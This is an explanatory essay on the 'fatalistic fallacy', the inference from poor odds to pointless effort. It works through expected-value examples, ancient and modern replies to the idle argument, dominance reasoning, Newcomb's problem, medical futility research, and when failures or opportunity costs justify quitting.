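# The Fatalistic Fallacy: Do Poor Odds Justify Giving Up?

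## The inference and the terms needed to examine it

The fatalistic fallacy is a name for reasoning that, because a desired outcome is unlikely, it is pointless to do anything that would improve its odds. The conclusion can cover actions, such as campaigning or starting a treatment, and attitudes, such as hoping for the outcome or resolving to pursue it. The name is not established. Writers on logic use "appeal to probability" for something close to the opposite mistake, taking an event for granted merely because it could happen, but they have no settled term for inferring "pointless" from "unlikely". A more neutral name is the fatalistic inference, which is useful because philosophers disagree about when, if ever, giving up on poor odds is reasonable.

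People draw the inference in many parts of life. A doctor may hold back a treatment because the patient will almost certainly die anyway. A voter stays at home because the party they favour is sure to lose. Some people who want to limit climate change have decided that it is too late and that cutting emissions now would achieve nothing. Supporters of a political reform drop it when they hear that it has no realistic chance of passing. A writer doesn't submit a manuscript because publishers reject nearly everything they receive.

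### The unstated premise

Most people who reason this way state a premise and a conclusion but leave out the connection between them. The full inference is as follows.

1. This outcome would be good, but it is unlikely.
2. When an outcome is unlikely, nothing a person does can change its chance by more than a negligible amount.
3. It is pointless to do something that changes the chance of a good outcome by only a negligible amount.
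4. So it is pointless to do anything to make this outcome likelier.

An unlikely outcome is not always hard to influence, though people tend to assume, without saying so, that it is. A houseplant in a bone-dry pot is unlikely to survive as things stand, but watering it will probably save it. "Unlikely" describes the current situation, while influence is how much the situation would change if somebody acted. A particular unlikely outcome may also be hard to influence, but the grounds for thinking so have to come from the facts of the case.

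Some philosophers would fill the gap with a different premise, that a rational person may treat chances below some threshold as zero. Their argument needs no claim about influence, and it has to be assessed separately.

### Odds, influence and value

In discussions of poor odds, probability usually means degree of confidence. A reform bill comes to a vote once, so nobody can count how often it passes in a hundred tries. Someone who gives it a 2% chance is as confident that it will pass as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 2 of them red. People easily lose track of how confident they are. *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who decide that something is probably false and then plan as if it were certainly false, even though they might admit, if asked, to a 30% chance of being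 wrong.

The level of an outcome is its current probability. The difference made by an act is how much the act changes that probability. If a bill has a 2% chance of passing and a campaign would raise that to 3%, the level is 2% and the difference made is one percentage point. People often quote odds without making clear whether they already include the effort. A figure of 3% might be a venture's chance before anyone has worked on it, or its chance after everyone has tried their best. If the figure includes the effort, the effort can account for at most three percentage points.

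Influence can also be slight where the odds are good. In a close election between two candidates, each has a chance of winning near 50%, and a single ballot hardly changes it. According to Pew Research Center's *Voters’ and nonvoters’ experiences with the 2024 election*, many Americans who did not vote that year said they disliked politics or did not think their vote would make a difference. Among the 57% of nonvoters who had no regrets, 35% thought their vote would make no difference and 31% disliked politics, according to Pew figures given in the magazine Governing. Nonvoters could doubt the effect of one ballot whatever they thought of their candidate's chances.

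Decision theorists compare acts with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. It corresponds to the average value one would get by repeating the act many times. The opportunity cost of an act is the value of the best alternative use of the same effort.

### A reform with a 2% chance

Suppose a reform would be worth 5,000 units if it passed and nothing if it failed. The units can measure anything one cares about, as long as burdens are measured on the same scale. The reform has a 2% chance of passing, and a campaign with a burden of 20 units would raise that to 3%. The campaign would therefore raise the reform's expected value from 100 units (2% of 5,000) to 150, a gain of 50 units for a burden of 20.

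In a variant of the case, the campaign still uses 20 units but raises the chance only to 2.1%. The expected value rises from 100 to 105, so the campaigners give up 20 units to gain 5.

| | Chance of passing | Expected value of the reform | Gain from the campaign | Gain minus the cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 2% | 100 | none | none |
| Campaign, main case | 3% | 150 | 50 | 30 |
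| Campaign, variant | 2.1% | 105 | 5 | −15 |

The level is 2% in both cases, but by expected value the campaign is worth running in only one. Somebody who knows only the level cannot tell which case they are in. They also need to know the difference made. With these numbers, the campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of reform by 0.4 of a percentage point, because 0.4% of 5,000 is 20. Better odds would not make the weak campaign worthwhile. If the reform had a 60% chance and the campaign raised it to 60.1%, the expected gain would still be 5 units, for a cost of 20.

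Opportunity cost can overturn the favourable verdict. If the same effort could produce a gain of 60 units in another cause, the campaign, with its gain of 50, is a worse use of that effort, even though it is better than doing nothing.

The fatalistic inference is still tempting despite this arithmetic. Even when the campaign works as well as it does in the main case, the reform fails 97 times in 100, so the campaigners will most likely spend their 20 units for nothing. One point in dispute is whether a rational person may give that fact more weight than it already has in the expected value calculation.

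### Impossible, fated, or too expensive

No act can raise the probability of an impossible outcome above zero, so giving up on it needs no further argument. Intensive care doctors have tried to distinguish impossible outcomes from improbable ones. *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), written for five critical care societies, recommends that clinicians reserve "futile" for interventions that cannot achieve their physiological goal. It proposes "potentially inappropriate" for treatments that have at least some chance of doing what the patient wants, but which clinicians oppose on other ethical grounds.

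Doctors use "futility" more loosely than that. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* (Karam, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules trauma doctors use to decide when to stop resuscitating patients who are bleeding heavily. It distinguishes "physiological futility", where a procedure has a 0% chance of working, from "quantitative futility", where doctors go by a threshold such as a 90% or 95% likelihood of death. On the Futility of Resuscitation Measure, a scoring tool for patients aged 60 and over, a score above 20 points corresponds to a 95% chance of death. About one in twenty of these patients survives, so survival is unlikely but far from impossible.

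*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often a small chance of recovery remains when treatment ends. It covers 1,431 patients at one American centre who died after doctors withdrew life support, or after their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. Small groups of specialists reviewed each case, and each specialist estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive had life-sustaining treatment continued. In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put that chance at 1% or more. All the specialists reviewing a case agreed on at least 1% in only 227 cases (16%), and the median estimate was below 1%. Stopping life support leaves such a patient with practically no chance, so the estimate is also roughly the difference that continuing would have made. Elmer and colleagues fear that pessimistic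 impressions feed "therapeutic nihilism", the conviction that treatment does no good. Their figures are evidence against treating all these deaths as certain, but they do not settle whether a 1% chance justified continuing treatment.

Fatalism in the philosophers' sense is a much stronger claim than pessimism. Hugh Rice, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, notes that the everyday word refers to resignation in the face of events people think inevitable, whereas philosophers usually mean the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from how they do. Richard Taylor's *Fatalism* (1962) begins by describing someone who holds that view. Such a person thinks even their own behaviour is outside their power and would find it pointless to deliberate, since people deliberate only about what they believe is up to them.

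If fatalism were true, nobody could make a difference to any outcome, likely or unlikely, so poor odds don't support it. A person who gives the reform a 2% chance has granted that it might pass. Causal determinism, the thesis that earlier causes settle everything that happens, doesn't make effort pointless either, because a campaign would itself be one of the causes. Philosophers since antiquity have discussed the argument that fate makes effort pointless, but that argument assumes the outcome is already settled, not just improbable.

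A person can also accept that an effort would help and still decline to make it because it would use too many resources. For example, one of the bleeding patients can use a vast volume of donated blood, and American hospitals have faced local and national shortages, so somebody else may need the blood given to a patient with very little chance. A doctor can cite this opportunity cost as a reason to stop without pretending that transfusion has no effect. Karam and colleagues suggest stopping earlier for older patients with severe brain injuries and continuing for younger ones with a single penetrating wound, since younger patients can survive even after massive transfusion.

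People discussing the same treatment can fall on different sides of this distinction. *Access to systemic anti-cancer treatment in mesothelioma* (Taylor, Drury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of who receives drug treatment for mesothelioma, an incurable cancer that asbestos causes in nearly every case. Around 60% of patients die within a year of diagnosis, but drugs can slow the disease, ease symptoms and lengthen life. In one study, 70% of doctors named therapeutic nihilism as a key barrier to recommending chemotherapy. Patients who declined chemotherapy tended to weigh its benefits against its harms, saying that they wanted to protect their quality of life and that the benefits looked small beside the side effects. A doctor who thinks treatment is pointless because the disease is incurable has not made that comparison, though some of the 70% may have had in mind colleagues who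 had looked at the evidence and judged the drugs' effect to be slight.

### Where critics and defenders part

Critics of the fatalistic inference hold that a low chance of success does not by itself settle whether to give up. They multiply how much the effort would raise that chance by the value of success, then weigh the result against what the effort requires. In the main version of the reform case, they would campaign. Their opponents recommend giving up at least some long shots, meaning projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. Many of these opponents accept the arithmetic but argue that the effort usually does more good elsewhere. Others reject the arithmetic for very small chances, because it can commit a person to chasing minute probabilities of enormous prizes. Some philosophers think both camps give the odds too much importance. They hold that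 whether an aim is right does not depend on its prospects, and that a person can have good reason to stand by a cause that will almost certainly lose.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. The campaign's one-point effect is stipulated, but real campaigners have to estimate theirs. They may suspect that a reform has only a 2% chance because nothing improves its odds, and they may wonder how much to trust the 2% figure.

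Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Many people work on a campaign, so it is unclear how much one volunteer's share of a one-point gain in its chance of success is worth, or whether it is worth anything if the campaign would go ahead without them. Decision theorists also disagree about whether a rise from 2% to 3% deserves the same weight as a rise from 98% to 99%. Finally, people who are confident that a reform will succeed may work harder for it and so raise its odds, and philosophers disagree about whether that effect is a good reason to be confident.

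## The case that the inference is a mistake

### Fate and the doctor

An ancient argument resembles the fatalistic inference but concerns fate instead of odds. The Roman statesman Cicero presents it in *De Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC) as a reason not to call a doctor.

1. If fate has settled that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
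3. Fate has settled the matter one way or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Greeks called this the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who lived by it would never do anything. Cicero points out that the argument can be made without mentioning fate: if it has always been true that you will recover, then you will recover with or without a doctor, and if it has always been false, no doctor can help. This version needs only the principle that every statement, including those about the future, is either true or false.

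Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, accepted, like other Stoics, that fate settles everything, so he attacked the "whether or not" instead. Fate could not have settled that Laius would father Oedipus whether or not Laius ever slept with a woman, or that the wrestler Milo would compete at Olympia whether or not he had an opponent. Such outcomes are "co-fated" with the events they depend on. Similarly, if you are going to recover, that may be because you are going to call a doctor, with both settled by fate. In that case, you would be wrong to conclude that you would recover without one.

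Chrysippus contrasted these with "simple" outcomes, which will happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this example inapt, because when Socrates dies depends on what he does. A better example would be that he will die some day.

This reply does not deny fate. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of wartime precautions. They may save you, and if they do, you were fated to take them. Carneades, a sceptic of the second century BC, answered the version about truth by arguing that a true forecast doesn't cause the event it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* illustrates his view with a man who gets cancer,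 seeks treatment, recovers and dies of something else at 100. A forecast made decades earlier that he would not die of cancer would have been true, but the treatment still cured him.

The argument still has defenders. Hildebrandt offers a new version and lists attempts by two other philosophers, Brennan and Lockie, to defend their own. All three are arguing about what would follow if earlier causes settled everything.

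### The air-raid shelter

Buller (1995), in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism*, notes that the idle argument has lasted far longer than Richard Taylor's argument of 1962, though Taylor's has attracted more critics. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, says the idle argument was very popular in London during the bombing of the Second World War. In his example, you set off for the shelter when the siren sounds, and the fatalist tells you that either a bomb is going to kill you in this raid or none is. If one is, any precautions you take will be ineffective. If none is, they will be superfluous. So there is no point in taking them. People extended the belief to particular bombs, each of which either "had my number on it" or did not.

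Dummett rejects the fatalist's conclusion but accepts nearly every step of the argument for it. Suppose that no bomb is going to kill you. Dummett allows that, in one sense of "if", it follows that no bomb will kill you even if you stay out of the shelter. Logic textbooks define such a sense, in which an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If you are in fact going to the shelter, then "if you stay out, you will survive" is true in this sense simply because you will not stay out.

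But for the same reason, "if you stay out, a bomb will kill you" is also true. The two sentences don't conflict, because you never stay out. Dummett then says that precautions are effective when you will survive if you take them and die if you don't. The sentence that the fatalist has established, that you will survive even if you stay out, is compatible with both of these conditions, so it gives no reason to think that the shelter is useless. If the fatalist means "if" in a stronger sense, in which the two sentences would conflict, then "you would survive outside the shelter" no longer follows from "you will survive", because the shelter may be what saves you.

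The philosopher Robert Stalnaker found a different fault in 1975, in a passage that Charlow (2022) quotes in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*. If you suppose that you will survive, it may be reasonable to conclude that precautions are unnecessary, but this does not strictly follow. You can combine two conclusions into an "either way" only if each follows strictly from its own supposition. Charlow adds that sensible precautions always have a point, because they reduce risk. Someone who survives a raid in a shelter can usually think there was some chance the shelter saved them.

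Charlow's remark brings probability into the discussion. Dummett counts precautions as effective only when you will live if you take them and die if you do not. Few precautions or political campaigns are all or nothing in this way.

### The argument without fate

In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Bledin gives the fatalist a slightly different argument, about which choice leaves you better off. You are eating supper when the air-raid siren sounds. If you are going to die in the raid, you are better off staying where you are than cutting supper short to trudge outside. If you are going to live, you are also better off staying. So, whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying.

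Decision theorists call this pattern dominance reasoning. One act dominates another if it has a better result in every possible state of affairs. It then seems obvious that one should choose the dominant act, without asking how likely each state is. Opponents of the reform campaign can reason in the same way. The reform is worth 5,000 units and the campaign uses up 20, so there are four possible results.

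| | Reform passes | Reform fails |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 4,980 | −20 |
| No campaign | 5,000 | 0 |

Whether the reform passes or fails, people who stayed out of the campaign are 20 units better off than if they had joined. So, the argument goes, they should not campaign.

This argument must be flawed, because it would rule out nearly all effort. The four numbers would be the same if the campaign raised the reform's chance of passing from 2% to 90%, giving campaigning an expected value of 4,480 units, compared with 100 for doing nothing. They would also be the same for a reform that was almost sure to pass. Charlow gives the example of a smoker who enjoys smoking. Whether or not he gets cancer, he would rather have smoked, but it would be absurd for him to conclude that he should go on smoking.

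The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey identified the mistake in a section of *The Logic of Decision* (first published in 1965) headed "Dominance, and a Fallacy". The blog Commonplaces and Comments (2011) summarizes his example, an argument for nuclear disarmament. There will be either war or peace. If war comes, it will be less terrible without nuclear weapons, and if peace lasts, it is better to live in peace without them. So a country should disarm, whatever values one gives the four outcomes. But nuclear weapons might make war less likely by deterring it. Jeffrey wrote that dominance reasoning is sound only with the extra premise that the probabilities of the conditions, here war and peace, are the same whichever act one performs. Supporters of disarmament would have to argue for that premise, for instance by claiming that a greater risk of accidental war cancels any gain from deterrence.

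The campaign's opponents also leave out its effect on the reform's chances. Because of that effect, the columns of their table don't have fixed probabilities. Jeffrey's remedy was to give each act its own probabilities for the columns. With the campaign, the reform has a 3% chance of passing, so the expected value is 3% of 4,980 minus 97% of 20, or 149.4 − 19.4 = 130. Without the campaign, the chance is 2% and the expected value is 2% of 5,000, or 100, so campaigning is better by 30 units.

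If the opponents used 2% in both rows, they would get 80 for the campaign and 100 for no campaign. With 3%, they would get 130 and 150. The campaign loses by 20 units whatever figure they choose, because using the same figure in both rows amounts to assuming that the campaign achieves nothing.

Under the heading "A Fatalist Fallacy", *Lecture 3* (Briggs 2014) gives an example that does not involve fate. A student thinks she has a 60% chance of passing next week's exam and wants to go to a blues festival instead of studying. She would rather have gone to the festival whether she passes (5 units against 3) or fails (−5 against −7). If her chance of passing is 60% either way, the festival has an expected value of 1 and studying has an expected value of −1. But the 60% may be an average over what she might do. Suppose her chance is 80% if she studies and 40% if she doesn't. Then studying is worth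 1 and the festival is worth −1, so studying is the better choice.

### Columns that effort cannot change

Another remedy is to divide up the possibilities differently. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose framework Jeffrey was revising, gave each column a single probability, so his theory works only if the choice of act doesn't affect which column is true. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set out two conditions for trusting dominance reasoning. There must be a way to divide the possibilities into columns whose probabilities don't depend on the act, and one act must be better in every one of those columns.

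For the reform, suitable columns would describe what the campaign could achieve. If a campaign never harms the reform, the three possibilities are that the reform would pass anyway, that it would pass only with a campaign, and that it would fail either way.

| | Passes anyway (2%) | Passes only with a campaign (1%) | Fails either way (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 4,980 | 4,980 | −20 |
| No campaign | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

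The expected values are still 130 and 100, but now neither act is better in every column. Staying out is better by 20 units in each of the two outer columns, and campaigning is better by 4,980 in the middle one. The earlier table hid the middle column by splitting it between "passes" and "fails", depending on what people did.

Bledin treats the air raid in the same way. A large bomb would kill you wherever you were, a small bomb would kill you only if you stayed at the table, and if no bomb fell near you, you would survive anywhere. Bledin assumes these three possibilities are equally likely, values survival at 100 and death at −100, and subtracts 1 for the bother of going to the shelter. The expected value is then about 32 for going to the shelter and about −33 for staying.

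Bledin accepts the fatalist's claim that staying is better "whether or not you are going to be killed" if it means that staying is better supposing you know you will die, and also better supposing you know you will live. The fatalist goes wrong by applying this conclusion to someone who does not know. His argument would show at most that you should finish your supper if you already knew how the raid would end for you.

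### What carries over to unlikely outcomes

Refuting fatalism does not show that people are wrong to give up because the odds are poor. They can agree with everything Chrysippus, Carneades and Dummett said and still conclude that campaigning for the reform is pointless.

Part of the diagnosis does carry over. The idle argument keeps the outcome fixed while the person considers different actions. Someone who hears that a reform has a 2% chance makes a similar mistake if they keep that probability fixed whatever anyone does. Briggs's student treats her 60% the same way. Asking "2% if people do what?" is enough to correct the error.

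A more careful person might accept that the campaign would raise the chance to 3% and still call it pointless. They can reason like the wartime fatalist, adding only "almost certainly", that the campaign will almost certainly be either ineffective or superfluous. This is true, since in 97 cases out of 100 it fails, and in 2 the reform would have passed without it. In those 99 cases, the campaigners would have done better to stay at home. Unlike Dummett's fatalist, who overlooked the possibility that the shelter makes the difference, this person has noticed the corresponding possibility and dismissed it as too unlikely.

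The expected-value calculation includes that last case. Staying at home has a 99% chance of saving 20 units, an expected saving of 19.8, and a 1% chance of losing 4,980 units, an expected loss of 49.8. The difference is the 30 units by which campaigning came out ahead. So an effort can be worth making even if you will almost certainly regret it. Similarly, a seat belt makes no difference on almost every journey, because there is no crash, but hardly anybody concludes that wearing one is pointless.

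One of Dummett's own examples shows the difference between having poor odds and being unable to improve them. He imagines a chief who dances to make his tribe's young men brave on a lion hunt, and who keeps dancing after the hunt is over but before he has heard how it went. Dummett thinks the chief needs no guarantee to have a motive for dancing, only grounds to believe that dancing makes their bravery more probable and that he can dance when he chooses. When observers report that the men were cowards, the chief stops. Dummett suggests that the chief now thinks dancing would make "no significant difference" to the probability, and that the men would still be overwhelmingly likely to have been cowards. The second claim can be true when the first is false. If dancing raised the chance that they had been brave from 1% to 5%, cowardice would still be overwhelmingly probable, but the chief would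 have made a difference of four percentage points. Only the first claim gives him a reason to stop.

### The expected-value rule

The calculation for the reform can be put in general terms. Let *p* be the level, *d* the difference made, *V* how much better success is than failure, and *c* the cost of the effort. If nobody makes the effort, the expected value is *pV*, counting failure as zero. If somebody does, it is (*p* + *d*)*V* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *dV* − *c*. By expected value, then, the effort is worth making when

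*d* × *V* > *c*.

The level *p* does not appear in the rule because it is in both expected values and cancels out. The critics' main objection is that the fatalistic inference bases its verdict on *p*, when the verdict depends on *d*, *V* and *c*. A low *p* may still be a sign of a low *d*, but that is a separate, factual question.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that success is worth the same however it comes about and that a failed effort leaves nothing useful behind. If the campaign would give its volunteers skills worth 15 units whether or not the reform passed, its net cost would fall from 20 to 5. The formula also treats *d* as a net figure, since campaigns can provoke opposition. A campaign with a 1.5% chance of saving a reform that would otherwise fail and a 0.5% chance of defeating one that would otherwise pass still makes a difference of one percentage point.

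A weaker principle is enough to show that "pointless" is too strong. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley argues that when two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one should choose the act that gives the preferred outcome the higher chance. He regards this as a basic condition of rational action. Suppose that a campaign used up none of the 20 units, so that the only possible outcomes were that the reform passed or failed. On Bradley's principle, a 3% chance of the reform would then be better than a 2% chance. People who say that campaigning is pointless because the reform is unlikely would have to deny even this. If they say only that it isn't worth 20 units, they are no longer relying on the odds alone, and they have to say what the campaign would achieve.

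When trying uses up resources, the usual defence of the rule is based on what happens over many choices. Suppose people ran campaigns like this one for a hundred unrelated reforms. They would use 2,000 units in total and, on average, get one more reform through, worth 5,000. The average gain would be 30 units per campaign, although most campaigns would achieve nothing. But there is about a 37% chance that none of the hundred campaigns would make the difference, and the campaigners would then lose all 2,000 units. With smaller chances, a gain would become likely only after far more campaigns, and nobody lives long enough to run a million of them. Someone who rejects the rule for very small chances could therefore accept it for a 1% gain across many projects.

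The rule also assumes that the effort causes the increase in the odds. An act can be a sign of success without contributing to it, and decision theorists disagree about whether that should count. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put in the million only if they predicted that you would take one box. Schmidtz and Wright calculate that, on Jeffrey's method, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Yet the contents are already fixed, and taking both always gives you $1,000 more than taking one. Evidential decision theorists count what an act is a sign of and take one box, while causal decision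 theorists count only what an act brings about and take both. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's problem supports the causal view but that examples devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one. Jeffrey, in *Chapter 4*, a later text on decision, questions whether Newcomb problems are genuine decisions at all. Campaigns could raise a similar problem. If people mostly campaign for reforms whose time has come, reforms with campaigns will pass more often even if the campaigns do nothing. Joining one would then be a sign that the reform will pass but would not help it, so the causal view would not count the correlation as a reason to join. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, applies the distinction to therapy. People who see a therapist are more likely to be anxious, but therapy does not cause their anxiety, so dominance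 reasoning may be right for them although it is wrong for a student deciding whether to study. Schmidtz and Wright would ignore a correlation if they knew that the act had no influence, but they would take it into account if they could not rule influence out, and most campaigners cannot rule it out.

### Giving up under the rule

Critics of the fatalistic inference can still reject some long shots. The weak version of the reform campaign fails the rule's test, and even an effort that passes may be the wrong choice if the same resources could do more good elsewhere.

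Good odds alone do not justify an effort either. Suppose Briggs's student would have a 65% chance of passing if she studied and a 55% chance if she went to the festival. Passing is worth 10 units more than failing, so studying gains her 1 unit on average, but she gives up 2 units of fun. She should go to the festival, even though she would probably pass if she studied. If studying raised her chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points, she should study, even if the increase was only from 5% to 30%.

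The same is true of the air raid. Bledin values survival at 200 units more than death and sets the loss from going to the shelter at 1 unit. If there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a small bomb would fall nearby, going to the shelter would gain you 0.2 units on average, less than the 1 unit you would lose, so you could reasonably finish your supper. The fatalist would also finish his supper, but he would do so even if the chance were one in three.

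## The case for dropping long shots

The most practical reason to drop the reform campaign is that the effort it takes might do more good elsewhere. Suppose the same 20 units of effort would gain 80 units in another project, such as a vaccination drive. Choosing the campaign then means giving up 80 units to get 50.

There are two correct ways to compare the projects. The first subtracts the 20 units of effort from each, which leaves 30 for the campaign and 60 for the rival. The second ignores the effort and subtracts the rival's 80 from the campaign's 50, which leaves −30. Either way, the campaign is 30 units behind. Subtracting both the 20 and the 80 from the campaign's benefit would count the same effort twice. With the rival available, the campaign has to raise the reform's chance by 1.6 percentage points to be worth choosing, because 1.6% of 5,000 is 80. When the alternative was to do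 nothing, 0.4 points was enough.

This argument also has limits. The first 20 units of effort put into the rival might gain 80 and the next 20 only 40, in which case a group with 40 units should do both projects. An organiser also can't assume that volunteers will move to the better cause when the campaign closes. If only a quarter of them did, they might gain about 20 for an effort of 5, a net gain of 15, which is half of what the campaign would have achieved.

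### "Small is better than zero"

People who cling to a long shot often argue for it without considering the alternatives. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this reasoning in the discussion under *Just Lose Hope Already* (2007), his short post against stubbornness. The post describes Casey Serin, a 24-year-old web programmer who lied on mortgage applications to buy eight houses and ended up owing banks $2.2 million. Serin refused to declare bankruptcy or get a job, and tried to take out a mortgage on a ninth house. Another example is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which borrowed more and more as its profitable trades disappeared, until it owed $124.5 billion against $4.72 billion of its own. Yudkowsky advises readers to "be ready to admit you lost".

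A commenter called Doug objected that the chance of success is small if you continue and zero if you give up, and "small is better than zero". Yudkowsky replied that people say exactly this when he asks them why they buy lottery tickets.

The comparison works because everything Doug said is true of a lottery. Suppose a ticket costs 2 units and gives a one in 10 million chance of winning 5 million. Buying it raises the chance of winning above zero, but the ticket is worth half a unit on average, so the buyer can expect to lose 1.5. In terms of the expected-value rule, "zero if we stop" shows only that *d* is greater than zero. The argument is good only when trying is free, because it leaves out how large *d* is, what success is worth and what trying costs. It would justify buying the ticket at any price.

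People often wrongly assume that a long shot has no chance without their effort. If a reform has a 3% chance with a campaign and a 2% chance without one, campaigning adds only one percentage point.

Doug had gone on to qualify his argument, saying that one should give up if the expected utility of continuing is lower than that of giving up. Another commenter pointed out that he had still left out the chance of succeeding at something else, which people lose if they keep at a failing project.

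Yudkowsky then went further than his lottery example supports. He said he couldn't think of one case in his experience where the argument had turned out to be a good idea, and that a strategy with a tiny probability of success simply fails. This is close to the fatalistic inference. Commenters quickly gave counterexamples. One had recently made a bid with a 10% chance of winning in the card game 500, because passing or making the other available bid would certainly have lost the game.

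Another commenter, Anne, suggested a dying patient who is offered an experimental treatment that will probably fail. Somebody replied that whether to try it depends on what it costs and what else those resources could do. Yudkowsky said that he had never met the situation in real life, and that such a patient should sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the body in the hope of later revival. He thought the chance of cryonics working was much better than small. Other commenters doubted that estimate, and one asked whether cryonics relied on the same argument he had dismissed. Still, he gave Anne the right kind of reason for giving up a hope, which is that it gets in the way of a larger one.

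Part of this disagreement was about the word "small". One commenter thought Yudkowsky must have meant vanishingly small chances, and that the claim was plainly false for chances like one in three. Another thought the context did not support that reading.

Serin's behaviour is also less obviously foolish than the post suggests. A commenter noted that someone who owes $2.2 million and can't pay has little to lose by doubling the bet, since he already faces bankruptcy. The banks would bear the extra loss. Whether a long shot is worth taking can therefore depend on whose costs are included in *c*, and people who gamble with other people's money will persist longer than they should.

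In 2018 Yudkowsky complained about the opposite habit. He had noticed that most people, unless personally driven to finish a project, seemed to need something like a 70% chance of success to keep working through its bad periods. He thought this was poor decision theory, and he didn't want to have to inflate people's confidence to keep them working. The two complaints are compatible, since a 30% chance is much higher than a lottery ticket's. Someone who insists on 70% would turn down a 30% chance of 1,000 units for an effort of 50, an expected net gain of 250, and accept an 80% chance of 60 units for the same effort, an expected net loss of 2.

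One person who replied to him asked why anybody should keep working on something they were neither driven to do nor paid for, and did not expect to succeed. This person suspected that many people who blame poor motivation never believed the project was as valuable as its organisers claimed, and find it awkward to say so. If that is right, some of those who drop out at 30% actually disagree about *V*, and ask for better odds because it is more polite.

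### When failures are a reason to stop

So far the chances have stayed fixed, but people usually decide whether to quit after a few failed attempts, which are evidence about the odds. Suppose a project has a 25% chance of being possible. If it is possible, each attempt has a 20% chance of success. Success is worth 100 units and ends the project, and each attempt costs 2 units.

Suppose 25 of 100 such projects are possible. On the first attempt, 5 of the 25 succeed. Of the 95 projects that fail, 20 are possible, so after one failure the chance that a project is possible is 20 in 95, or about 21%. On the second attempt, 4 of those 20 succeed, leaving 16 possible projects among 91, or about 18%. Each further failure lowers the chance again.

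| Failures so far | Chance that the project is possible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected prize from the next attempt | After its cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 21.1% | 4.2% | 4.21 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 3.5% | 3.52 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 2.9% | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 12.0% | 2.4% | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 1.97 | −0.03 |

An attempt breaks even when the chance that the project is possible is 10%, because 10% × 20% × 100 = 2. A fifth failure lowers that chance to just below 10%, so one should stop after five failed attempts. Making a losing sixth attempt for the sake of a seventh would not help, because the seventh would be an even worse bet.

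The project was a long shot from the beginning. This plan has about a 17% chance of success, yet it is worth 7.6 units on average. Making up to twenty attempts would raise the chance to nearly 25% but lose 7.8 units on average, because three times in four all twenty attempts would be spent on something impossible.

The 10% cutoff depends on the prize and the 2 units spent on each attempt as much as on the odds. If the prize were 5,000 units, one should stop only after the twenty-third failure. If those 2 units could always gain 4 elsewhere, the cutoff would be 20%, and one should stop after the second failure.

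Economists call such choices bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) set out the standard version for one person, who chooses repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one that is either good or bad. They define the cost of trying the risky option as an opportunity cost. The best policy is to keep trying until the probability that the option is good falls below a cutoff, then switch permanently to the safe one. In their version a good option keeps paying out after the first success, so an attempt can also reveal a lasting source of income, and the person should keep trying for longer. With the numbers above, and each round counting 10% less than the one before, the cutoff falls to about 3.8% and the person should stop after ten failures.

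Failures count against continuing only when they are evidence that the next attempt is less likely to work than one had thought. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed the simpler test of quitting if the chance of success stays the same after each try, as in a lottery. That test doesn't always work. If people knew for certain that a project was possible and that each attempt had a 5% chance, every attempt would be worth 5 units for a cost of 2, and a hundred failures in a row would be no reason to stop. A lottery ticket is a bad purchase the first time, and losing doesn't make the next one any worse.

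### What has already been spent

By the fifth failure, the person in the example has used up 10 units. Those units are gone whether or not the person tries again, so they cancel out when we compare trying again with stopping. Letting them influence the decision anyway, perhaps because stopping would seem to waste them, is called honouring sunk costs.

The psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985) discuss an executive's plan to start building new nuclear power stations before protesters could organise, since nobody would abandon a $2.5 billion project once the concrete was poured. They accept that people do think like this but call the reasoning irrational, however compelling it may seem. There is often a sound reason to finish such a project, which is that the remaining cost is lower. A half-built power station needs only the other half of the money, so finishing it can be worthwhile even if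 starting it was not. That reason disappears if the second half turns out to cost as much as the whole station was supposed to.

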